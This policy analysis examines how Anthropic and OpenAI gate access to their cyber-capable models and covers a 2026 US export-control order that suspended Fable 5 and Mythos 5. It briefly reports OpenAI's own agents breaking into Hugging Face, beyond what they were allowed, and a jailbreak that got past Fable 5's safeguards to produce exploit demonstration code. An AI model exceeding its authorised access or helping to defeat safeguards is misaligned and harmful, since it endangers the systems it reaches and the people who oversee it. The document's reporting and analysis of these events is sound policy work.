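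In June, many federal agencies were still waiting for access to Mythos, though intelligence agencies already had it. The Decoder counts the National Security Agency among the first 50 or so users. Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter, who described frustration among the technology chiefs of other agencies. One of the five said that many were "arbitrarily blocked" while private companies used the model, and blamed the White House Office of the National Cyber Director, which had largely kept decisions about AI models out of the agencies' hands. Another had heard nothing from that office about Mythos. Anthropic had held its own briefings for the technology chiefs in early May.

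A fourth source was more sceptical, saying that agencies would still have to check each flaw and decide what to do about it, and that the cyber director's office had in some cases lobbied for wider access. Some agencies were already working with industry to speed up their patching without waiting for the model. Even so, the agencies' main difficulty was that their own government had not let them accept access. A public body needs that permission as well as the developer's, so an application form at Anthropic would not have solved the problem.

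### Objections to the selection and Anthropic's reasons

Only insiders could know how Anthropic chose its partners. An uninvited organisation could not tell whether the company had rejected it or never considered it, so it had no decision to appeal against.

Being chosen also brought a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security services, and their competitors outside the scheme had neither the model nor the credits. Palo Alto Networks estimated that frontier models, including Mythos Preview and OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Several partners also had business ties to Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered Mythos Preview through their clouds, and Amazon, Google and Broadcom had recently agreed to supply Anthropic with more computing capacity. None of this shows favouritism, because almost any list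 of critical software makers would include these companies. But without published criteria, outsiders could not check whether commercial interests had influenced the less obvious choices.

The partners had also agreed to limits on sharing what they found, and lawmakers objected that smaller organisations would lose out. US Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic in May that nobody should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. Anthropic loosened the limits that month so that partners could share key information outside the programme (Quartz, 2026). Glasswing had no formal way to request a correction, but outside pressure produced one within about six weeks of the launch.

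The first group's narrowness also drew comment. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described the scheme as limiting Mythos to "a few major technology companies". That description does not account for the 40 or so unnamed organisations, but Anthropic's own account of the June expansion confirms that water, power and healthcare had been thinly covered. Even the June yardstick of 100 million people favoured large organisations. A regional hospital group with two million patients falls far short of it, however serious an attack on the group would be.

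Anthropic's best answer is that the hospital benefits anyway. If Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, and a few dozen suppliers can protect a very large share of the world's computers. This is a good reason to start with the makers of widely used software. But those updates would not fix software that the hospital wrote for itself, or mistakes in how it set up its network.

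The other main reason was urgency. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, some possibly without safeguards. On that estimate, two months spent consulting on admission rules would have used up a sixth to a third of the defenders' head start.

Limited capacity is a weaker justification. The White House cited computing power as a reason for keeping the list short, but Anthropic denied that it was a constraint. The company did ration Fable 5 among its subscribers in June for lack of capacity, but demand for a product sold to the general public is little evidence of whether Anthropic could have served another 70 organisations. Staff time may have been scarcer, since someone had to check each partner's security and help it handle what it found.

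Urgency justifies Anthropic's choice of the first 50 partners without a procedure, but it is a weaker reason for choosing the next 150 that way, whom the company announced eight weeks later. By then Anthropic had a working idea of which partners it wanted, and it would have taken only days to publish a description of them in advance, with an address for requests.

### From invitation to application

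On 9 June, Anthropic said it was planning a programme that would let security organisations apply "in a more systematic manner". Before the programme opened, the company tried a more limited form of access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published on 21 August, explains that the greatest risk arises when a user can instruct the model directly. Business customers could use Claude Security to have Mythos 5 scan code they owned and receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they could not ask it for an exploit. Anthropic was working with security companies to build the model into their products on the same principle. This arrangement requires the developer to control the task but lets it worry less about who the user is.

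The application route opened on 6 October, six months after the launch. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced that security teams could apply for one of three tiers, each including Mythos models. The details below come from Anthropic's public guide to the programme, *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
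| **Typical work** | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, building exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids or interbank transfers |
| **Who may apply** | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| **Users allowed** | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| **Target for a decision** | Two days | Two weeks | None |
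| **Who reviews** | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |

Applicants can now know in advance what they must prove. A testing firm seeking Red Team Access can show a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with suitable certificates, and a recent client reference or piece of work. This partly solves the problem of the unknown four-person firm, which a category such as "trusted auditors" leaves open. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval.

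Every tier also has conditions. Organisations must confirm they have certain security controls, which are stricter in the higher tiers. Anthropic normally keeps records of use to look for abuse, and it forbids some activities to everyone, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. Organisations may use their access to work on their own systems, but they need separate approval to serve clients.

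The process for correcting access decisions is less developed. An applicant who asks for a higher tier but qualifies only for a lower one receives the lower one while the review continues. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days with better evidence, but the application goes back to Anthropic, and the guide provides for no appeal to anyone else. The company also keeps "sole discretion" to narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies.

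Existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access, the tier with the least predictable admission process for newcomers. It has no target time for a decision, and the guide does not explain what part the US government plays in one or what the government looks for. Anthropic says most operators of critical infrastructure do not need this tier, because Defense Access covers ordinary protective work.

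Approved customers often can't use the model immediately. On most business products, an administrator has to switch on access, and customers who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days. Red Team reviews were already taking longer than two weeks because of high demand.

On 9 November, Anthropic replaced the model again. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites cybersecurity organisations to apply for Mythos 5.2, and biomedical research organisations to apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens sent to the model and $40 per million it produces, down to about a third of what Mythos Preview cost. Government teams can apply to the security programme like any other organisation, and Anthropic aims to answer their requests for Defense Access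 in two days. ENISA, which had to negotiate its own terms, waited about three months between the offer and its first tests.

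## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber: applications, identity checks and tiers

OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber, its scheme for security workers, on 5 February 2026, eight months before Anthropic let security teams apply for its Mythos models. Most applicants can already use the model as ordinary customers, but if OpenAI approves them, it refuses fewer of their security requests. OpenAI reserves a few specialised models for approved organisations.

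### From a pilot to Daybreak

OpenAI launched the pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and its most capable so far at security work. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that restrictions meant for attackers had also obstructed defenders, since either might ask the model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". Under the pilot, individuals could get past some of these restrictions by verifying their identity. Teams that wanted an even more permissive model could only express interest in an invitation-only programme.

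On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 retrained to refuse security requests less often and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. The company said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with higher tiers for users willing to verify more about themselves. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure.

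OpenAI launched its range of security products, Daybreak, the same month, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Trusted Access became the set of rules for using it. In June the US government asked OpenAI to begin the release of its next general model, GPT-5.6, with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). The model's flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already in use when OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers on 10 August. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general models for everyday defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security research and authorised attacks.

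### What approval changes

A security request can fail at two points. Classifiers may block, slow or redirect it before the model finishes answering. If they let it through, the model may still decline, because OpenAI trained it to refuse dangerous tasks. Blue relaxes the classifiers without changing the model's training, while Red gives access to models that OpenAI has retrained to refuse less.

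OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the answers to two linked requests about a publicly known flaw. The user first asks for a working demonstration of an attack, which a defender could use to check a repair. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 flags the chat as a possible risk or offers a harmless substitute, such as a tool that looks for outdated versions. For an approved user, it writes the demonstration. The user then asks for a test of the attack on a live website. GPT-5.5 declines even for the approved user and suggests a safer check, while GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack procedure and tries it on a practice server.

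In August OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests of this kind, including ones to combine several flaws into one attack or get past a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests and the same model under Blue completed 2.0%. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and its replacement, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0%. Blue therefore adds almost nothing for advanced work. The test left out the routine defensive work that Blue is meant for, so it cannot show how much Blue helps there.

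One of the August examples is a request for a program that bypasses a password prompt on Apple computers and decrypts a browser's cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write it, but GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, although OpenAI offered both models in the Red tier. In May, OpenAI had listed credential theft among the activities its safeguards would still block for approved users, and a stolen cookie can let a thief into an account without a password. The published request includes no information about whose computer the program is for and no evidence of permission, so OpenAI had to rely on its earlier check of the customer and on monitoring afterwards.

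What an approval is worth also depends on the model. By late November, OpenAI's terms set these combinations:

| Model | Without approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
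| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing customers only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

A researcher with only Blue therefore gets looser safeguards on older models and standard safeguards on the newest. OpenAI has said it is working to extend Blue to Astra but has given no date.

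### One researcher and one company

A freelance researcher applies through a ChatGPT page that shows which requirements the account does not yet meet. Applicants must be at least 18, live in a supported region and pay for an eligible plan. They must also turn on Advanced Account Security, which requires two secure ways of signing in. At least one must be a physical security key (a small device holding a login secret that nobody can copy off it), not a passkey saved on a phone.

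The researcher can start the identity check only after that. Willison's (2026) blog post *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, which has the same title as OpenAI's April announcement, describes this check as a photo of a government-issued ID, processed by a company called Persona. OpenAI then reviews the application. An approved researcher gets Blue and has to switch it on before sending a request, because it is off by default.

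The researcher cannot apply for Red. In August OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals, but its November terms restrict Red to organisations, though "some individuals may have access as an exception". Since nobody can apply for an exception, this small part of the scheme is improvised.

Any employee of a company can start an application inside OpenAI's products, but an administrator must submit it. OpenAI may ask about the company's security expertise, its planned work and the workspace it will use. One approval covers both the API and ChatGPT, including Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The company's administrators then choose which staff or projects get the looser safeguards. Governments apply through a separate form.

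The Red tier requires separate approval. According to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*, an organisation in this tier must have its staff sign in through a single company login and give a second proof of identity. To use GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November, the organisation needs another approval and must send its API requests from internet addresses that OpenAI has listed in advance.

Neither the researcher nor the company may test a system without its owner's permission, resell the access or build it into a product for customers. Security firms that work for clients can join a separate partner programme, whose members include Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that partners may use the models on a client's behalf but may not pass them on to the client. A hospital without its own security researchers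 could get help this way if it can pay one of these firms.

### Uses that OpenAI cannot see

Under an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, OpenAI does not keep some business customers' requests. That protects confidential code but leaves OpenAI with little to examine if a customer misuses the model. In April OpenAI warned that it might restrict its permissive models in such settings and on other companies' platforms, where it may not know who the user is or what the request is for.

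OpenAI has since replaced some of these restrictions with conditions. Its *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (11 August 2026) announced both tiers on Amazon's cloud service, though customers there still need OpenAI's approval. Customers have to arrange Zero Data Retention separately from Daybreak approval. OpenAI's troubleshooting guide now allows GPT-6 Cyber projects to have Zero Data Retention if the customer also sets up a system called Private Safety Processing.

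OpenAI has similarly relaxed its rule on separating internal work from customer traffic. Under OpenAI's June terms, applicants had to reserve a whole organisation or workspace for internal security work. A company that also serves customers through OpenAI's API can now enable Daybreak for selected internal projects instead.

### The terms as a governed route

Trusted Access has a public application procedure set in advance, which Glasswing lacked in April. Its published terms describe account security much more precisely than how OpenAI decides who gets access.

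| What a governed route needs | What OpenAI's terms provide |
|---|---|
| Criteria | Exact for age, plan and account security, general for the review |
| Decision time | None |
| Reasons for refusal | No details of the checks behind a failed verification |
| Appeal | None, though some applicants may try again |
| Monitoring | Yes, with safeguards that remain after approval |
| Grounds for revocation | Exact for a lapsed plan or weakened account security, broad for misuse |
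| Outside oversight | None |

When reviewing applications, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It gives no weights or minimum standards for these factors. The last factor probably favours makers of widely used software, much as Anthropic's yardstick of 100 million affected people did. OpenAI also states in its terms that "Approval is not automatic" and that a purchase or contract does not guarantee it, so a company that meets every published requirement may still not know whether it will be approved.

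An applicant also cannot plan around a date for getting access, because OpenAI says that the identity check may be quick but the final timing depends on a wider review and on setting up the account. Anthropic, by contrast, now publishes target times for its two lower tiers. Waiting does less harm to an applicant for Blue, who can use the ordinary model in the meantime, than to one who needs a specialised model available only with Red.

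OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule a failed verification or describe the checks behind it. Some of those checks should stay secret, since an impostor could use the details to prepare a better application. But a second reviewer inside OpenAI, or an outside body bound to secrecy, could examine a disputed case without revealing anything to the applicant. OpenAI is more open to correction after it grants access. A customer whose plainly defensive request is blocked can send support the error message and a description of the task.

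By mid-November, OpenAI had found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It apologised and told the account holders to reapply under the current requirements, but did not promise to restore anyone's access. Judging from its notice, the fault seems to have let some people through without a proper check, though the company did not say so explicitly. If so, OpenAI could remove people it had wrongly admitted, but doing so delayed the legitimate researchers among them.

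The rules on account security make revocation more predictable. Individuals can lose approval if they turn off Advanced Account Security or no longer have a qualifying key on the account, and OpenAI's notice states which requirement changed. They can reapply after fixing the problem, but must repeat the identity check and wait for another review. OpenAI also gave notice before raising the standard, announcing in August that individuals would need hardware keys from 1 September. Existing users eventually had until 1 October.

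OpenAI keeps the most discretion over who can use GPT-6 Cyber, its most dangerous model. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that the model went first to a small number of approved customers because of concern that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands. The terms describe the security set-up these customers need, but give no criteria for choosing them from among the Red organisations. OpenAI plans to extend the model to all Red customers, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Until then, an organisation that passes the two published application stages still faces a selection much like Glasswing's.

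### Numbers admitted and results

In April, OpenAI said it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Neither that announcement nor the August one includes the number of applications, refusals or revocations. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether the scheme admits small organisations as readily as large ones, or how often OpenAI later finds it has approved the wrong person.

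Much more information is available about the models' abilities. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs website code, and an attacker could have combined them. Google fixed the more serious one after OpenAI reported it. The researchers also found more than 400 flaws that could give an intruder greater control of a machine, all in the core of a popular operating system. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity, and Mozilla soon began releasing fixes.

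These results show why defenders would want the models, but they come from OpenAI, which needs no approval to use them. The public evidence from approved parties is mostly testimonials. Jared Atkinson, the chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to complete tasks that his firm had failed to complete with earlier models after trying on and off for weeks. His account is useful because he is a specialist, but OpenAI chose his firm for early access and published the quotation in its launch announcement. Anthropic's reports on Glasswing at least gave counts of flaws for some named partners.

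The models behind OpenAI's checks have also become more capable. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests and did not expect it to be much more capable than the general model. GPT-6 Cyber produced working attacks for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber's hacking ability as Critical on its own risk scale, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber. A mistaken approval could therefore do considerably more harm in November than in May.

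### Objections to access by identity

An identity document establishes a person's name and age but not how they will use the model, and a criminal with a clean record can have one. OpenAI also monitors use, limits the approved purposes and makes customers sign legal attestations, and the action plan it published in April calls for stronger vetting as a model becomes more powerful or permissive. The identity check still deters people who fear being caught, because OpenAI has the name of any verified customer who attacks someone, but it does little against a state's hackers using a front company. In May OpenAI acknowledged that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users were targeting and whether they had permission.

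Attackers also have reason to steal an approved account. The hardware key protects well against stolen passwords, since a thief who has only the password cannot sign in, but it does not stop an intruder who controls the researcher's computer while the researcher is logged in. For GPT-6 Cyber, the list of permitted internet addresses makes a stolen API key harder to use elsewhere.

Vetting users does not stop a model from exceeding its instructions. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI launched the two tiers while still investigating how its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI said GPT-5.6-Cyber had not been involved, but it recognised that looser safeguards add risks from misaligned models as well as from malicious users. It urged customers to isolate the models from sensitive systems and use a mode that checks an agent's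 riskier actions before they run. It later trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

Privacy is a more practical worry for individuals. A freelance researcher has to show an identity document and accept monitoring of sensitive work, but gets only Blue. A company employee may avoid the personal identity check, because OpenAI can verify the organisation instead, and may get Red. OpenAI says the check helps it evaluate requests responsibly. That justifies asking who the applicant is, but doesn't explain why the people who disclose most about themselves get the lower tier.

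The scheme also lets a company decide who counts as a defender. OpenAI raised this problem itself in April, writing that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Its solution was to use clear, objective criteria and automate the checks over time. The rules on plans, keys and identity documents fit this description, but the review that follows does not, because OpenAI judges an applicant's risk and likely contribution to security by standards it has not published.

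Those judgements could hurt smaller defenders most. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricting the model gives large companies a useful head start, but argues that independent maintainers of open-source software remain exposed to automated attacks. Some maintainers can get help without Red. OpenAI offers selected maintainers free credits and conditional access to its code-scanning product, and by April it had provided free scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects. Through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced on 3 September, OpenAI is committing $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services. The subsidy could remove the cost for a small water company, but the company would still need OpenAI's approval to use the restricted models.

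## The June 2026 export-control order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving either model to foreign nationals without a licence. In response, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Congress had passed no law for licensing AI models, so the department relied on export controls, which normally restrict the goods and technical knowledge that American companies may send abroad. The department lifted the order after 18 days.

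### From the letter to the restoration

The dispute began when Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, reported to the government that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. An administration official cited in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said that the government then tried unsuccessfully to get Anthropic to pause the release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

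The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Outlook Business reported that the company said it had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The shutdown took longer. Willison (2026) was sending Fable 5 a test message about once a minute and received the last reply just before 10 pm.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in the words of a letter seen by Bloomberg and quoted in Fortune (2026). *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 partners, all American, including major companies and government agencies. Four days later Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models.

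| 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 approved US organisations |
| 1 July | The general public, worldwide | Approved US organisations |

Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on releases of current and future models. Commerce kept the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

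Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company will let government testers examine its most capable models and their safeguards before a broad release, and will set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests, especially in routine coding and debugging, so the settlement still hinders ordinary programmers.

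### Why a rule about foreigners cut off everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The requirement therefore applied to a German engineer in Texas on a temporary visa and, on its wording, to an American customer in Berlin.

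Blocking foreign internet addresses would have cut off users in Berlin but not foreign nationals in Texas. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once, with criminal and civil penalties for violating it. Turning the models off was the only sure way to comply that evening.

The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including those in the United States. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that such a control could keep some of the researchers needed to fix the problem away from the model. Lutnick did not exempt Anthropic's foreign employees until 26 June, two weeks into the repair work, in a letter that also exempted the foreign employees of every organisation on the approved list. This solved the practical problem of checking users' nationalities, because Anthropic could check which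 organisation they belonged to instead.

The order did not cover the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic said access to all its other models would continue, and Outlook Business reported that early users could still access Mythos. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites a source who thought the National Security Agency (NSA) might keep earlier versions under existing arrangements.

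Reports about partners abroad conflict. The Next Web (2026) reported that European members of Glasswing, including NATO, lost access without notice. They most likely lost Mythos 5 and kept Mythos Preview, but the reporting does not confirm this. The article also lists ENISA among those cut off, although the agency had only been offered a place.

The order gave American allies no special treatment. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was testing them. The prime minister's office asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance".

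### The legal instrument

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS usually controls exports through a public list of items, but it can also write privately to one company to say that the company now needs a licence for certain exports. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, because the duty to get a licence begins when BIS informs the company. BIS can send one without public notice or consultation.

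Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, typically about particular customers. A letter covering every foreigner in the world had no precedent.

Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

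- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

The order covered people inside the United States through the concept of a *deemed export*. When an American company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreigner on American soil, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. For example, a company that shows a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer in Seattle needs the same licence as if it had sent the design to India, because the engineer could take the knowledge home.

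Lawyers doubted that the rule applied because a customer who asks Fable 5 to draft a contract sees only the contract, whereas the engineer has seen the design.

### Whether an answer from a model is an export

The argument against the government starts from the fact that a user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that potential access to technology is not a "release" because it does not reveal the technology. Three BIS opinions on cloud computing, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, similarly said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that Commerce did not already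 have that power, though legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt.

The government has a stronger argument if it treats the model's answers, rather than the model itself, as the export. Rozenshtein notes that the regulations define technology as information "necessary" for developing or using controlled items, which can include equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 writes attack code for someone in another country, that information has clearly left the United States, whether or not the model has. Answers can also be used to train a second model, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek in China, copy its models' abilities this way, which makes it harder for the company to argue that the models' answers transfer none of their abilities.

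Neither argument fits the letter well. Lutnick restricted the two models, not particular kinds of answer, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build. The Harvard essay compares distillation to recovering source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can sometimes do this, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. Distillation is at least as laborious, so it is hard to see why the rule should treat it more strictly.

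The order's breadth was a separate weakness. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports about the models gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about hostile military intelligence services. But Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, and Lutnick's letter also covered Canada and Britain, which are not among them.

The department's position was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, since the weights are the technology itself, and weakest for ordinary customers, who were almost all of the people affected. An order limited to attack code would have been easier to defend, but officials would then have had to show that Fable 5's safeguards were failing to block that code.

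### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, sued the government in the federal court in Washington. The company builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers, asked the court to set the order aside, and said it would seek an early injunction.

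The restoration came eight days later, and Legion dropped the case. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a July notice from Legion's lawyers at Spencer Fane, confirms the dismissal. No judge ruled on whether a model's answer is an export, so Commerce could use the same theory again, and an affected customer would have to litigate the question from the beginning.

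Anthropic did not join the suit. When asked about the suit, the company pointed to a statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly. Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks earlier, and a long court fight over its newest product would have looked bad to investors. Relying on courts to correct such orders is a general problem because the party best placed to challenge an order may have strong reasons to settle.

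### The government's security reasons

Lutnick did not explain the danger in his letter, so the government's case comes mostly from what officials and politicians said afterwards. Trump adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Rozenshtein, Sacks's position was that Anthropic had refused either to fix the fault or to withdraw the model, and that export controls were a last resort.

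A more alarming account came from Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, who quoted the head of the NSA, General Joshua Rudd, as saying that the system "broke into nearly all of our classified systems" within hours. it-daily's *U.S. Export Controls on AI Models Escalate* cautions that the agencies have not confirmed this, and Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* describes the break-ins as controlled tests. If the account is roughly right, it explains the haste, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and a jailbreak that defeated all of Fable 5's safeguards would have made that ability available to any paying customer.

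Amazon's jailbreak seems to have done much less. It got Fable 5 to point out some software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only the outer margin of its safeguards, where they block harmless work as a precaution.

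These are the company's own tests. Its first statement, on 12 June, mentioned the discovery of minor, known flaws but not the demonstration code, which it described only on 30 June. But Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". On the public evidence, Anthropic had the stronger technical argument.

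That does not make the first night's decision unreasonable. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an analysis by the export lawyer Loveless, presents the case for stopping the deemed export first and judging the technical merits later. When officials cannot yet tell a trivial jailbreak from a serious one, a short suspension does little harm compared with what it might prevent, and suspending a hosted model is easy to reverse. But this argument weakens as the suspension continues. Within 24 hours Anthropic had reviewed what it believed to be the report behind the order, and by 15 June the two sides' experts were meeting, yet the models stayed off for another two weeks.

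It was also unclear what would end the suspension. The official cited by Axios said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems. Sacks, quoted in InfoQ (2026), wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the safety problem so that Fable 5 could return "as soon as possible". Anthropic could work on the safety problem by retraining a classifier, but it could not speed up the government's work on its own systems.

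### The Pentagon dispute and the charge of retaliation

Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, because the government had done so a few months earlier. The facts of that earlier dispute are in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, for which it considered Claude unsafe. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel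 it to provide Claude without restrictions. The Pentagon was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

Anthropic refused, and the government carried out the first threat. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government's measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum, which it wrote after taking two of the three measures. Fortune (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) notes that a narrower case, about a different supply-chain rule, was still pending in a federal appeals court in Washington.

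The ruling does not cover the June order, which a different department issued under a different law, but it does make suspicion about the order's motives reasonable. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether safety or dislike of the company motivated the decision.

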